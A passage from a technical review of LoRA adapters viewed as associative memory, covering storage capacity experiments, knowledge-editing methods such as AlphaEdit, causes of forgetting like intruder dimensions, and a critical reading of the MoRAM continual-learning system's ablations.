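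On a model with 2.2 million parameters, LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, and full fine-tuning stored 3.95. The adapters reached a capacity limit, since quadrupling the number of training sequences barely increased the bits stored. After 128,000 training steps, a rank-16 adapter held 620,000 bits when trained on either 2,048 or 4,096 sequences, and 653,000 when trained on 8,192. Adapters on the feed-forward matrices stored 51% more per parameter than adapters on the attention matrices.

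If components were separate slots of equal size, a rank-16 adapter would hold sixteen times as much as a rank-one adapter. With every matrix adapted, it held about 23 times as much, so components seem to store more together than alone. This ratio may fall with longer training, because the rank-one adapter was still improving faster when the runs ended.

Tan and colleagues also put rank-one updates on every linear layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, for a total of 168 components. After 16,000 training steps on 3,200 random sequences, the adapter had stored 54% of the bits. That is equivalent to about 1,700 complete sequences, or ten per component. Each sequence contains 64 associations between a context and its next token. Longer training raised the total.

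Pre-training did not help here. A rank-16 adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on a frozen network with random weights and 2.96 on a pre-trained network. (Both adapters could also rescale the network's output scores. Without that, the random network's scores were too small for confident predictions.) The result fits quite well with Stepanyants and colleagues' explanation that prior knowledge helps to store a story because it already predicts much of it. Prior knowledge can't predict random tokens, and it makes them harder to store. Before the adapter was trained, the small pre-trained model needed 1,165 bits for a 704-bit sequence, so the adapter first had to undo the model's confident wrong guesses.

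### Thousands of facts at rank one

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, provide the most direct test with real facts. They gave a rank-one update to each of the three feed-forward matrices in all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for a total of 96 components. They trained these adapters on facts from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, choosing questions the model had never answered correctly.

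The adapters learned all of 500 new facts and 98% of 3,000. The test was fairly lenient, since it accepted any answer that contained the right name. Even so, the second result is about 30 facts per component. If each component held only one fact, recall should have failed soon after the first hundred facts.

The limit of one fact per component applies to a single matrix, while these 96 components work together across many nonlinear layers. This probably explains part of the result, but if a fact is spread over components in several layers, it isn't stored in a slot.

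Learning the new facts also affected the rest of the model's knowledge. Pletenev and colleagues sorted about 21,000 questions by how reliably the model could answer them, before and after training. In almost every set-up, more answers got worse than got better. When the training data favoured certain entities, the model tended to default to a few overrepresented answers. It also learned some facts that were not in the training data. If the update had stored each fact as a separate entry with a selective key, none of these side effects should have occurred.

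Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, stored phone numbers in an even smaller part of a model, the feed-forward module of a single layer. They required the model to reproduce each number exactly. With ordinary training at rank 64, Qwen3-8B recalled every number in lists of up to about 3,200. The update had 64 components, or 192 if each of the module's three matrices had its own 64, so each component accounted for at least 16 numbers on average in the longest list.

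The same experiments show that low accuracy can come from the training method rather than a storage limit. At rank 64, ordinary training of Llama-3.1-8B gave an average accuracy of 59.3% over lists of up to about 8,000 numbers. A method that concentrates training on the tokens the model still gets wrong, or is likely to get wrong, reached 100% at the same rank, so the update could hold all the numbers.

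The new method is based on a probability threshold of 0.5. If the model always picks its most likely token, a token above the threshold is always picked, because no other token can be more likely. Training that token further therefore doesn't improve recall. But a single token below the threshold can cause errors in the rest of the sequence, because the model continues from its own mistake. In one set of long random sequences, a single position accounted for 28% of all first errors.

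Xu and colleagues also fitted a formula to the improvement in the average loss per token:

ΔL = C · r^α · ℓ^(−β) + b

Here r is the rank, ℓ is the amount of text to memorize, and C, α, β and b are constants fitted to each model and type of data. The formula explained over 98% of the variation in each data set. But the fit excluded runs whose loss had already fallen below the threshold, so the formula describes memories that are still incomplete. It also predicts recall poorly, because some models had an average loss near zero and still got almost every token wrong after an early mistake.

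A good fit is weak evidence for slots. If every component held the same number of items, the stored share would be proportional to r/ℓ, which is the formula with α = β = 1 and b = 0, but storage spread over all the parameters could follow the same curve. Capacity that grows in proportion to rank is equally weak evidence, because each extra component adds d_in + d_out parameters, however the network uses them.

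### Does an adapter fill up?

Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, tested the widest range of ranks, from 2 to 1,024, on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They used 1,000 to 20,000 tokens from two sources. One was a list of invented names and phone numbers, which the model had to recall digit for digit. The other was CounterFact, the set of false statements from the ROME experiments.

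Higher-rank updates recalled more, with diminishing returns. At each rank, recall held up to a certain load and then dropped, and it dropped earlier at lower ranks. A memory running out of slots would show this pattern, but so, eventually, would anything with a limited number of adjustable parameters. Back and colleagues did not remove single components to see which phone numbers disappeared, so their results show that capacity is finite but not whether it consists of slots.

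The limit they found is probably not a limit on storage. Choosing one of Llama's 128,256 tokens takes 17 bits, so 20,000 tokens carry at most 340,000 bits. A rank-two adapter on every matrix of this model has over 5 million trainable parameters, which could hold 10 million bits at Tan and colleagues' lower figure of two bits per parameter. If that figure applies to Llama, the adapters failed when they were only a few per cent full.

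A more likely cause is that training was too short. Every run had 1,500 steps of eight examples each, so the model saw each phone number less often as the list grew. Tan and colleagues trained their small models for up to 256,000 steps and found that stopping at 16,000 gave readings 14% to 34% too low.

Training length may also affect Back and colleagues' finding that low ranks are the most efficient. They divided the largest load that an adapter could recall reliably by its number of parameters, and this ratio peaked at around rank 4. But a rank-1,024 adapter has 256 times as many parameters as a rank-4 adapter, and the largest load in the test was only 20 times the smallest, so the high ranks could hardly have had the highest ratio. Tan and colleagues found the opposite trend between ranks 1 and 16, where storage per parameter rose from 2.39 to 3.40 bits.

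### Many small adapters or one large one

If low-rank adapters are efficient, dividing the material among many of them might help. Back and colleagues compared eight rank-4 adapters, each trained on an eighth of a 64,000-token phone book, with one rank-32 adapter trained on all of it. Both setups had the same total number of parameters. The eight small adapters kept a high accuracy when the researchers always activated the right one, while the large adapter saturated.

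This comparison isn't quite fair to the large adapter. Choosing the right small adapter already narrows the search to an eighth of the phone book, which is part of the recall task. The small adapters may also have had more training. The experiment used 1,500 steps, and if each small adapter was trained for that many, each number appeared in training eight times as often as it did for the large adapter.

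In tasks other than the phone book, the system has to choose the adapter itself. Back and colleagues trained one adapter for each of 15 research papers and chose among them by comparing the text of each question with the papers. Accuracy was well below that with perfect choices, and sometimes lower than with one adapter trained on all the papers. On NarrativeQA, which asks about long stories, Llama-3.1-8B with a single adapter scored 27.1 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers. With separate adapters for separate passages, it scored 20.0 using the best-matching adapter and 22.4 using the best three combined.

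Adapters worked better alongside the text than in place of it. With the story in the prompt and no adapter, the same model scored 33.8. Adding the three combined adapters raised the score to 38.8.

Combining adapters is also a good test of the key-value reading, because the sum of several updates is a longer list of components. If each component responded only to its own content, the extra components would add nothing to the output and recall would not suffer. But when Back and colleagues combined the adapters for the right papers, answers got steadily worse as the number of adapters rose from one to five. Their merging method, TIES, also discards some of the weights, which may account for part of the loss.

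Their simplest method doesn't have this complication. It combined the component lists of the three best-matching adapters without changing any components, and performance collapsed. Scaling the combined update down to a third of its size recovered most of the lost performance. Both versions used the same three adapters, so a poor choice of adapters can't explain the collapse. Components trained on one paper evidently respond to questions about the others too, and at full strength their combined output is large enough to disrupt the model.

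## Does overlap between keys explain forgetting?

The memory view explains forgetting much as it explains why Back and colleagues' combined adapters failed. A new key overlaps with an old input and adds an unwanted value to the output. But overlap alone doesn't determine how much a model forgets, and in several experiments the size of the update seems to matter more.

### What the memory view predicts

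Let x be a hidden state from text that the model handled well before fine-tuning. The update changes the layer's output for x by

BAx = Σ bⱼ (aⱼ · x)

If every key is perpendicular to x, the output stays the same. If this holds in every adapted matrix, the later layers receive the same inputs as before, and the model's answer doesn't change.

When a key does overlap with x, the damage depends on the value too. By the gradient formula, a small component with key a and value b changes the loss on the old text by about

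(δ · b)(a · x)

where δ is the layer's error signal for that text. This product is zero if the key is perpendicular to the old input, but also if the value points in a direction that has no effect on the old answer. A method can therefore reduce forgetting by separating either the keys or the values.

Keeping new keys perpendicular to old keys is a weaker condition than keeping them perpendicular to old inputs. Suppose an old adapter has the key (1, 0) and a new one has the perpendicular key (0, 1). An old input of (0.8, 0.6) still produces a response of 0.6 from the new key, compared with 0.8 from the old one. Two adapters with different random seeds often nearly meet this condition without any added constraint, because the rows of A tend to stay close to their random starting values. But a random key typically responds about as strongly to old inputs as to new ones, so the condition gives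 no protection by itself.

### Projecting edits away from old keys

ROME keeps the average disturbance to old keys small. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to remove it altogether. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix K₀ and compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. An eigenvector with a large eigenvalue is a direction that the old keys use heavily. They discard every eigenvector with an eigenvalue above 0.01, put the rest in the columns of a matrix Û, and form the projection

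P = ÛÛᵀ

Multiplying an update Δ by P removes the parts of its keys that lie in the discarded directions. If ΔPK₀ = 0, then

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and the layer's output for all the sampled facts stays the same. In practice the eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so the 0.01 threshold makes this an approximation.

The projection has a drawback when keys overlap, as they do in the earlier example. To edit the output for k₁ = (1, 0) while preserving the output for k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the projection removes the part of k₁ that lies along k₂, which leaves (0.64, −0.48). This is 0.64 times the dual vector u₁, so the edit doesn't change the output for k₂. But its inner product with k₁ is only 0.64, so the value must be about 1.56 times as long as it would be without the projection for the edit to have its full effect. If the keys had an overlap of 0.96, the value would have to be almost 13 times as long.

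AlphaEdit then chooses the Δ that minimizes

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

The first term fits the new keys K₁ to their values V₁, the second limits the size of the update, and the third limits how much the update changes the outputs for the keys Kₚ of earlier edits.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. The table gives success rates, in percent, on the same three tests used for ROME. MEMIT is the method they modified.

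| Model | Method | New fact | Reworded prompts | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J | unedited | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |

AlphaEdit also kept Llama 3's scores on six general language tasks at their original level through 3,000 edits, while the scores for the other methods fell towards zero after 2,000. But Llama 3's score on neighbouring subjects fell by almost 22 points with AlphaEdit, so preserving a sample of Wikipedia keys doesn't preserve everything near an edited subject.

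### Where the protection fails

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reproduced these success rates and then continued to 10,000 edits. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits, as in the original paper, but deteriorated after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also weakened the models' refusals of unsafe requests.

One cause is that P comes from a finite sample of keys, so the projection leaks, and the leakage accumulates from edit to edit, according to *FedAlphaEdit* (2026). *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports that the norm of the edited matrices (the square root of the sum of their squared entries) also increased with every edit. In a run of 10,000 edits to Llama 3, it roughly doubled under AlphaEdit and grew more than tenfold under MEMIT. In a run of the same length, *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential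 Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) found that AlphaEdit gradually rotated the matrix's strongest singular vectors away from their original directions, and that the model's general abilities collapsed as they rotated.

A more basic objection is that the projection may not be what protects the model. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that P for Llama 3 is almost the identity matrix, and so changes very little, because only a few dozen directions had eigenvalues above the threshold. Switching the projection off barely affected any of the three scores in most of the settings tested, but raising the weight of the size penalty from 10⁻⁵ to 10 took the method from collapse to good performance.

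AlphaEdit's success is weak evidence that key overlap causes forgetting, because a size penalty shrinks the disturbance to every old input, however much its key overlaps with the new keys.

Yang and colleagues' next experiment supports the overlap account better. They lowered the threshold so that P removed more of the directions used by old keys. The model kept more of its correct answers about neighbouring subjects, as the account predicts, but did much worse on the new facts and reworded prompts. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains that if an edit's own key lies largely in those directions, the projection removes much of the edit too.

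Yang and colleagues' own method drops the projection and penalizes each weight according to its average squared gradient, which estimates how much the model's predictions depend on that weight. For a single token, the squared gradient is δᵢ²xⱼ², so the penalty is highest where old inputs are large (the key side) and the output strongly affects the predictions (the value side). On Llama 3, the method raised the average of the three scores only slightly, from 87.7 to 88.8.

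### Keeping adapters in separate subspaces

Continual learning trains a model on one task after another without access to the earlier data. *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed O-LoRA for this setting. O-LoRA trains a new adapter for each task, freezes the old ones, and adds a penalty that pushes the new adapter's subspace to be perpendicular to theirs.

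The penalty applies to the output side. Wang and colleagues write the update as AB, so their A is the matrix called B here. *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025) gives the constraint in the usual notation:

BᵢᵀBₜ = 0 for every earlier task i

The penalty separates the values of different tasks but leaves their keys free to overlap. A new component can still respond strongly to an old input, but its output is perpendicular to everything the old adapters can output. Code that applied the penalty to the matrix usually called A would separate the keys instead.

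The formula (δ · b)(a · x) suggests why this could work. Plain gradient descent builds the columns of B from the task's error signals, so new values perpendicular to those columns should tend to avoid the output directions that mattered most for the old task. Wang and colleagues make a similar assumption when they use the old adapter as a stand-in for the old task's gradients. But the penalty doesn't protect the pre-trained matrix's output in other directions.

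The method was tested on T5-large, an older language model, with a standard set of text-classification tasks and a longer sequence of 15 tasks. The table gives accuracy after training on the last task, averaged over all tasks and three task orders.

| Training method | Standard tasks | 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter, trained further on each task | 43.7 | 1.6 |
| A new adapter for each task | 66.4 | 61.2 |
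| A new adapter for each task, with the O-LoRA penalty | 75.8 | 69.6 |
| All tasks at once | 80.0 | 76.5 |

Most of the improvement over a single adapter came from keeping the old adapters fixed. The penalty added another 9.4 points on the standard tasks and 8.4 on the longer sequence.

The penalty also helped preserve general knowledge. After Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B to follow instructions, it scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects in which guessing gives 25%. Training on the sequence of classification tasks then reduced its score to 28.6% without the penalty and 33.6% with it.

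These results are good evidence that separating adapters reduces forgetting. They provide little evidence about whether overlap between keys explains forgetting, because the constraint applies to the values, at least as Wang and colleagues define it.

### Does training add entries or strengthen old ones?

The prediction assumes that fine-tuning adds new content alongside the old. In 2021, Hu and colleagues examined this assumption by comparing a LoRA update in the 48th layer of GPT-3 with the attention query matrix it modified. They used SVD to find the update's r input directions and r output directions, then measured how strongly the pre-trained matrix W₀ already mapped those inputs to those outputs. For comparison, they repeated the measurement with random directions and with W₀'s own strongest directions.

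| Rank | W₀ along the update's directions | Along random directions | Along W₀'s strongest directions | Norm of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 21.67 | 6.91 |
| 64 | 1.90 | 0.33 | 37.71 | 3.57 |

At rank 4, W₀ was 16 times stronger along the update's directions than along random ones, but far weaker than along its own strongest directions. The update was 21.5 times as large as W₀'s component along the update's directions at rank 4, but only about twice as large at rank 64. Hu and colleagues conclude that LoRA amplifies features that the model learned in pre-training but did not emphasize.

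This weakens the idea that an adapter simply inserts new entries, since a faint version of the mapping was already there. But the measurement ignores sign, so an update that cancelled a weak response would give the same numbers as one that amplified it. It also compares whole sets of directions, so W₀ might connect the same keys and values in different pairs. In practice, a response that becomes about 20 times stronger is also not very different from a new one.

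### Intruder dimensions

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the singular vectors of whole weight matrices before and after training. In LoRA models, some of the strongest singular vectors of W₀ + BA had low cosine similarity to every singular vector of W₀. They call these vectors intruder dimensions. LLaMA2-7B models trained with LoRA had them at adapter ranks up to at least 256, while full fine-tuning produced almost none.

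An intruder can lie within the space that W₀ already uses. In 4,096 dimensions, an even mixture of all the original singular vectors has a cosine of only 0.016 with each of them. *VeFA* (2025) also warns that a drop in cosine similarity between singular vectors doesn't always mean the model has forgotten something. Shuttleworth and colleagues therefore needed a more direct test.

They changed the strength of the top intruder in each matrix after training. If its singular value is σ, its output direction is u and its input direction is v, the new matrix is

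W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

where λ = 1 leaves the intruder unchanged and λ = 0 removes it. They measured forgetting as the increase in loss on the kind of text used in pre-training. For a LLaMA2-7B adapter trained on mathematics at rank 256, setting λ to 0.3 reduced forgetting by 33.3% and cost only 0.1% in test accuracy. A RoBERTa adapter for comparing questions lost 33.2% of its forgetting at λ = 0.7, with no loss of accuracy. Strengthening the intruders increased forgetting. As a control, the researchers weakened original singular vectors of similar strength, and forgetting got worse.

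This is fairly strong evidence that the intruders cause forgetting, and the effect involves overlap between keys. Scaling an intruder changes the output for an input x by (λ − 1)σu(v · x). If v were perpendicular to the hidden states of ordinary text, weakening the intruder could not have lowered the loss on that text. But the test doesn't measure v · x, so it can't distinguish a strong component with a small overlap from a weaker one with a large overlap. The search procedure that identifies intruders doesn't measure this overlap either, because it compares only output directions.

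Shuttleworth and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each LoRA adapter into the weights before starting the next task. Intruders accumulated because each task added its own. Models trained with LoRA had usually forgotten less than fully fine-tuned models after a single task, but over the six tasks they lost earlier abilities faster, especially at low ranks.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, predict when an intruder will appear. They use the singular values of W₀ to calculate a critical strength for each matrix. An intruder should appear once the largest singular value of the update passes it. Across 18 adapters, the prediction was within a factor of two for 82% of the matrices. (Thresholds within one adapter are so similar that using their median for every matrix does equally well, but the median has to be measured first.)

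They then tested whether forgetting depends only on the total size of the update. In a rank-256 adapter for Mistral-7B, they strengthened either the matrices predicted to be above the threshold or those predicted to be below it, keeping the total norm equal. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 4.9 in the original model to 9,340 in the first case and 39 in the second. On Llama and Qwen, the two perplexities differed by a factor of only about 1.5, so the Mistral result is extreme.

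The threshold also explains why full fine-tuning avoids intruders. In Xie and Alanwar's two fully fine-tuned models, the update was spread over about 350 to 400 directions, and its largest component was typically less than 1% of the critical strength. LoRA has to put a comparable change into a few directions, so each component is much stronger.

Reducing the strength of the update is a simple way to limit forgetting. Training the Mistral adapter at half the learning rate cut the increase in perplexity from 4.71 to 1.12 without hurting its mathematics score. Limiting the update to each matrix separately worked about as well as reducing all the updates uniformly. *The impact of LoRA on Oversmoothing* (ICML 2026) studies a simplified model of attention and also finds a transition between remembering and forgetting that depends on the norm of the update.

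Xie and Alanwar's threshold calculations don't use the model's inputs, so they can't establish how much the keys overlap with old text. But they show that crosstalk is at most half of the explanation, because a key with modest overlap can do serious damage if its component is strong enough.

### Similar inputs need to share keys

Removing all overlap between keys would also prevent useful learning. A model that learns a fact from one sentence should recall it when asked a reworded question, and in a linear layer this happens only because the key has a nonzero dot product with the inputs from both.

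We can add a third input, p = (0.96, 0.28), to the earlier pair. In this example, p comes from a reworded question about the subject of k₁, and k₂ comes from a question about a neighbouring subject.

| Stored key | Response to k₁ | Response to the reworded question p | Response to the neighbour k₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ = (1, 0) | 1 | 0.96 | 0.6 |
| dual vector u₁ = (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

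The dual vector protects the neighbour completely but transfers less of the new fact to the reworded question. Yang and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they strengthened AlphaEdit's projection.

Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026) argue in *Attention Is Not Retention* that storage and prediction unavoidably conflict, because reliable storage needs perpendicular keys, while training puts similar meanings close together to help with prediction. They call this the orthogonality constraint. To test it, they stored facts of the form "the attribute of an entity" in a plain sum of outer products, with 384-dimensional sentence embeddings as keys. The average cosine between keys was about 0.7. The memory recalled a single fact perfectly, but only 40% of the facts when it held five and 20% when it held ten.

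The average overlap can't fully explain this collapse. Suppose that all the vectors have length one, every pair of keys has the same cosine ρ, and every pair of values has the same cosine c. The right value then outscores each of its rivals by

(1 − ρ)(1 − c)

however many facts the memory holds. With ρ = 0.7, argmax recall would never fail unless the values were identical. The failures presumably came from uneven overlaps, where some questions were much more alike than others. Zahn and colleagues acknowledge that a precise limit would depend on the variation in the cosines as well as their average.

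Zahn and colleagues' conclusion that extra capacity can't overcome interference between similar keys is also too strong for linear memories in general. Kohonen and Ruohonen's dual vectors remove this interference for any linearly independent keys, however similar. Zahn and colleagues limit their claim to memories that write facts quickly while the model is in use, and they exclude slow training. Fine-tuning repeatedly corrects an adapter's errors, so the adapter can separate similar inputs better than a plain sum of associations can. But an adapter on one linear layer can't treat two inputs differently if that layer receives the same vector for both.

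### Training only a few slots

An explicit memory table avoids much of the overlap by reading only the best-matching slots. Lin and colleagues proposed fine-tuning such a table in 2025, and *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* tested the method on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The researchers added tables with 16,384 slots to three layers and first trained them on 50,000 general chat responses. They then trained the model on medical exam questions with the keys frozen. At each step they updated the values in only 512 slots per table, choosing slots that the model read unusually often on the current examples compared with general text.

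The table compares the best-balanced version with a rank-16 LoRA adapter and full fine-tuning. TriviaQA is a test of general knowledge, and WikiText is a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Method | Medical questions | TriviaQA | WikiText perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.15 |
| Sparse memory | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.72 |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.47 |
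| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.91 |

Sparse memory caused almost no forgetting, but it learned only about half as much as LoRA. Its gain was 25 more correct answers on 1,000 test questions. Another version, which could also learn how strongly to add the table's output, reached 37.8% on the medical questions, but its TriviaQA score fell to 22.3%. The method therefore lost part of its advantage on forgetting as it learned more.

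Replacing the existing feed-forward modules with memory tables, instead of adding the tables beside them, raised perplexity by about 26%, more than LoRA did, and lowered TriviaQA accuracy by 5 to 8 points. The tables' separate slots did not make up for the knowledge lost with the original weights.

The low forgetting fits the overlap account. But sparse memory also changed fewer parameters at each step, about 1.4 million compared with 9 million for LoRA, and had the extra round of training on general chat. The experiment didn't test these differences separately, and a LoRA adapter that learned as little as sparse memory did might also have forgotten less.

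## Does a continual learner built from rank-one slots work?

MoRAM (Mixture of Rank-1 Associative Memory), a system by Lu and colleagues, uses the components of LoRA updates as its slots instead of adding a separate memory table. On one sequence of eight language tasks, it forgot less than every other training method in the comparison. But in tests on images, most of its gain over simpler versions came from a step that concentrates the output on the best-matching component, and a linear associative memory has no such step.

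### How MoRAM works

MoRAM is a mixture of experts, a system that holds many small modules and uses only some of them for each input. In earlier mixtures, each expert was usually a whole LoRA adapter, and a trained router chose among them. Each adapter combines several rank-one components, and Lu and colleagues argue that routers choose badly among such combinations as the number of experts grows. They instead make each rank-one component an expert and use its key in place of the router.

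For each new task, MoRAM freezes all the existing components and adds r new ones to every adapted matrix. It then processes an input x in four steps:

1. Score every component, old and new, by sᵢ = (aᵢ · x) / √(Σⱼ (aⱼ · x)²). The squared scores add up to one.
2. Keep the k highest scores.
3. Divide these by a small number τ, the temperature, and apply softmax. This gives weights wᵢ that add up to one, and a low τ gives nearly all the weight to the highest score.
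4. At test time only, set a component's weight to zero if its score is not above 0.2.

The layer's output is

W₀x + Σ wᵢ bᵢ (aᵢ · x)

so each key counts twice, once in the weight and once in the usual inner product.

Take three components with responses of 8, 1 and −4. The square root in the first step is 9. With k = 2, the weights before pruning are:

| Component | Response | Score | Weight at τ = 1 | Weight at τ = 0.01 |
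|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| 3 | −4 | −0.44 | 0 | 0 |

The second step removes the third component because its score is negative, even though its response is stronger than the second component's. The last step removes the second component too. At τ = 0.01, the value Lu and colleagues used for images, the update outputs 8b₁, whereas ordinary LoRA would output 8b₁ + b₂ − 4b₃.

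MoRAM is no longer a linear memory. Suppose one input produces responses of 8 and 0 from two components, and another produces 0 and 6. A linear memory returns 8b₁ + 6b₂ for the sum of the two inputs, but MoRAM returns 8b₁ and practically nothing of b₂. As with TopKLoRA, the update can't be added to W₀ in advance, and the output depends on how the update is split into components.

Freezing a component doesn't guarantee that the system will still use it. If a later task adds a fourth component with a response of 9 to the first input, the scores of components 4 and 1 become 0.71 and 0.63. At τ = 0.01, the new component then gets more than 99.9% of the weight. The output changes from 8b₁ to about 9b₄, although a₁ and b₁ haven't changed. MoRAM therefore depends on new keys responding weakly to old inputs, as an ordinary memory does. But when a new key responds strongly, MoRAM can lose the old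 value instead of only adding noise to it.

### Less forgetting, but also less learning

Lu and colleagues first tested MoRAM on CLIP, a model that matches images to text labels. In the X-TAIL benchmark, the model trains on ten image collections in turn and must choose among labels from all ten. MoRAM added 16 components per matrix for each collection, ending with 160 per matrix. At most 16 of these were active for any input.

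Its final accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 79.2% for the next best method, CoDyRA, an earlier system by the same six authors. The standard deviation over three runs was below 0.2 points for both, so the gain, though small, is probably real. The gain was 5.6 points on a collection of textures, but there was none on the first two collections.

TRACE is a sequence of eight language tasks, including science questions, code completion and meeting summaries. After training on all eight, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat had an average score of 44.54 with MoRAM and 43.52 with TreeLoRA, the next best method. Both figures have a standard deviation of about one point, so this difference could be chance. The difference in forgetting is clearer. Between the end of training on a task and the end of the sequence, the score on that task fell by an average of 1.37 points with MoRAM and 3.46 with TreeLoRA.

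The average score just after the model trained on each task equals the final score plus seven eighths of the fall, because the fall covers only seven of the eight tasks.

| Method | Just after training on each task | After the last task | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter, trained further on each task | 50.5 | 34.3 | 18.5 |
| O-LoRA | 49.0 | 42.8 | 7.2 |
| TreeLoRA | 46.5 | 43.5 | 3.5 |
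| MoRAM | 45.7 | 44.5 | 1.4 |

MoRAM retained the most but started from the lowest score, and the same was true among the LoRA methods on the two smaller models tested. Its low starting score partly explains why it forgot less, and the sparse memory tables showed the same trade-off. On the longer sequence of 15 text-classification tasks, MoRAM scored 69.7%, practically the same as the 69.6% that Wang and colleagues reported for O-LoRA.

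Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on code, and they say that the components' independence prevented damage to unrelated knowledge. Their example is world religions, where MoRAM scored 82.46% and rank-32 LoRA scored 81.87%, a difference of one question out of 171.

### What the activation maps cover

The most direct evidence about what the components store comes from maps of where each one is active in a picture, made for one matrix in the eighth layer of CLIP's image encoder. After training on the first collection, which contains aircraft, component 0 was active on patches of an aeroplane and component 11 on patches of blue sky. The pattern for the same picture hardly changed after the second task or after all ten. Component 11 was also active on the sky in a picture from the ninth collection, which contains cars, before the model had trained on that collection.

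The published maps cover a few pictures of aircraft, cars and other objects. A summary over the whole test sets of the first two tasks agrees with the maps, showing that the second task's components stayed almost inactive on aircraft images. This is useful evidence that the new keys didn't interfere with the old inputs, at least in the layer shown.

The sharpness of the maps is less informative, because they show the weights after softmax. At τ = 0.01, a component that scores 0.05 higher than another gets 148 times the weight, so even random keys would produce maps with a few bright rows. A component that responds to sky in two different collections is more informative, but a random direction might also respond similarly to patches of similar colour. Comparing these maps with maps made from random keys would show how much training contributed.

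Accuracy also fell despite the stable maps. On Aircraft, the collection used in the maps to illustrate the absence of forgetting, MoRAM's accuracy averaged 44.1% over the ten stages of training but was 37.7% at the end, which implies an average of about 44.8% over the first nine stages. The loss may have arisen in other matrices or from confusion with the labels of later collections.

Lu and colleagues saved space by deleting the components the system used least. This removed about 30% of the stored parameters and lowered accuracy averaged over all stages only from 72.7% to 71.4%. To test whether component 11 is a slot for sky, someone would have to delete only that component and see which pictures the model then gets wrong.

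### Which step produced the gain?

The paper's most useful experiment is the ablation, in which Lu and colleagues tested versions of the system with different parts. The table gives final accuracy on X-TAIL.

| Experts | Method of choosing | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole adapters | learned router | 74.53% |
| Whole adapters | learned router, sharpened | 74.57% |
| Rank-one components | learned router | 69.76% |
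| Rank-one components | keys | 69.85% |
| Rank-one components | keys, top k only | 70.62% |
| Rank-one components | keys, with the 0.2 threshold | 71.08% |
| Rank-one components | keys, sharpened | 79.62% |
| Rank-one components | full MoRAM | 80.90% |

The paper lists the sharpened version before the one with the threshold. The rows can't be cumulative, because adding the threshold would then have lowered accuracy from 79.62% to 71.08%. Each of the three evidently adds one step to plain key-based selection. (The sharpened row may also include the top-k step, since the formula for the weights contains both.)

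Splitting adapters into rank-one components made the system almost five points worse. Replacing the router with the keys then gained 0.09 points, less than the run-to-run variation of 0.12 that Lu and colleagues report for MoRAM. On accuracy averaged over all stages, the keys did very slightly worse than the router. Key-based selection does save the router's parameters. Lu and colleagues write that it also resolves the router's ambiguity, but these figures don't show that it chooses any better.

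Sharpening added 9.77 of the 11.05 points that the full system gained over plain key-based selection. The sharpened softmax is what Gershman and colleagues call a separation operator, so MoRAM's largest accuracy gain came from a component that departs from the linear memory that inspired it.

Lu and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They tried eight temperatures on whole adapters, and the best result was 0.04 points above the original. This rules out the simplest rival explanation, that sharpening would help any mixture of experts. On their conference poster they conclude that "the structural win is fine-grained memory, not the sparsity machinery on top". But fine-grained components without sharpening were worse than whole adapters, so the gain seems to depend on both.

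It is still unclear whether the gain depends on the keys. The experiments lack a version with rank-one components, a learned router and sharpening. If that version also reached about 80%, the keys would be a convenient way to choose components, but not the reason for the gain.

The comparison is also complicated by the normalization in the first step, which keeps MoRAM's scores from exceeding one. If the unsharpened version passed these scores through an ordinary softmax at τ = 1, even a perfect match among 160 components would get only 1.7% of the weight. That version would be close to a plain average of all the components, and sharpening would mostly correct a problem that the normalization had created. A learned router can sharpen its own choices by learning larger scores, which may be why a lower temperature did nothing for whole adapters. The router for rank-one components could also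 have done this but still reached only 69.76%, which is slight evidence in favour of the keys.

### A whole adapter as the slot

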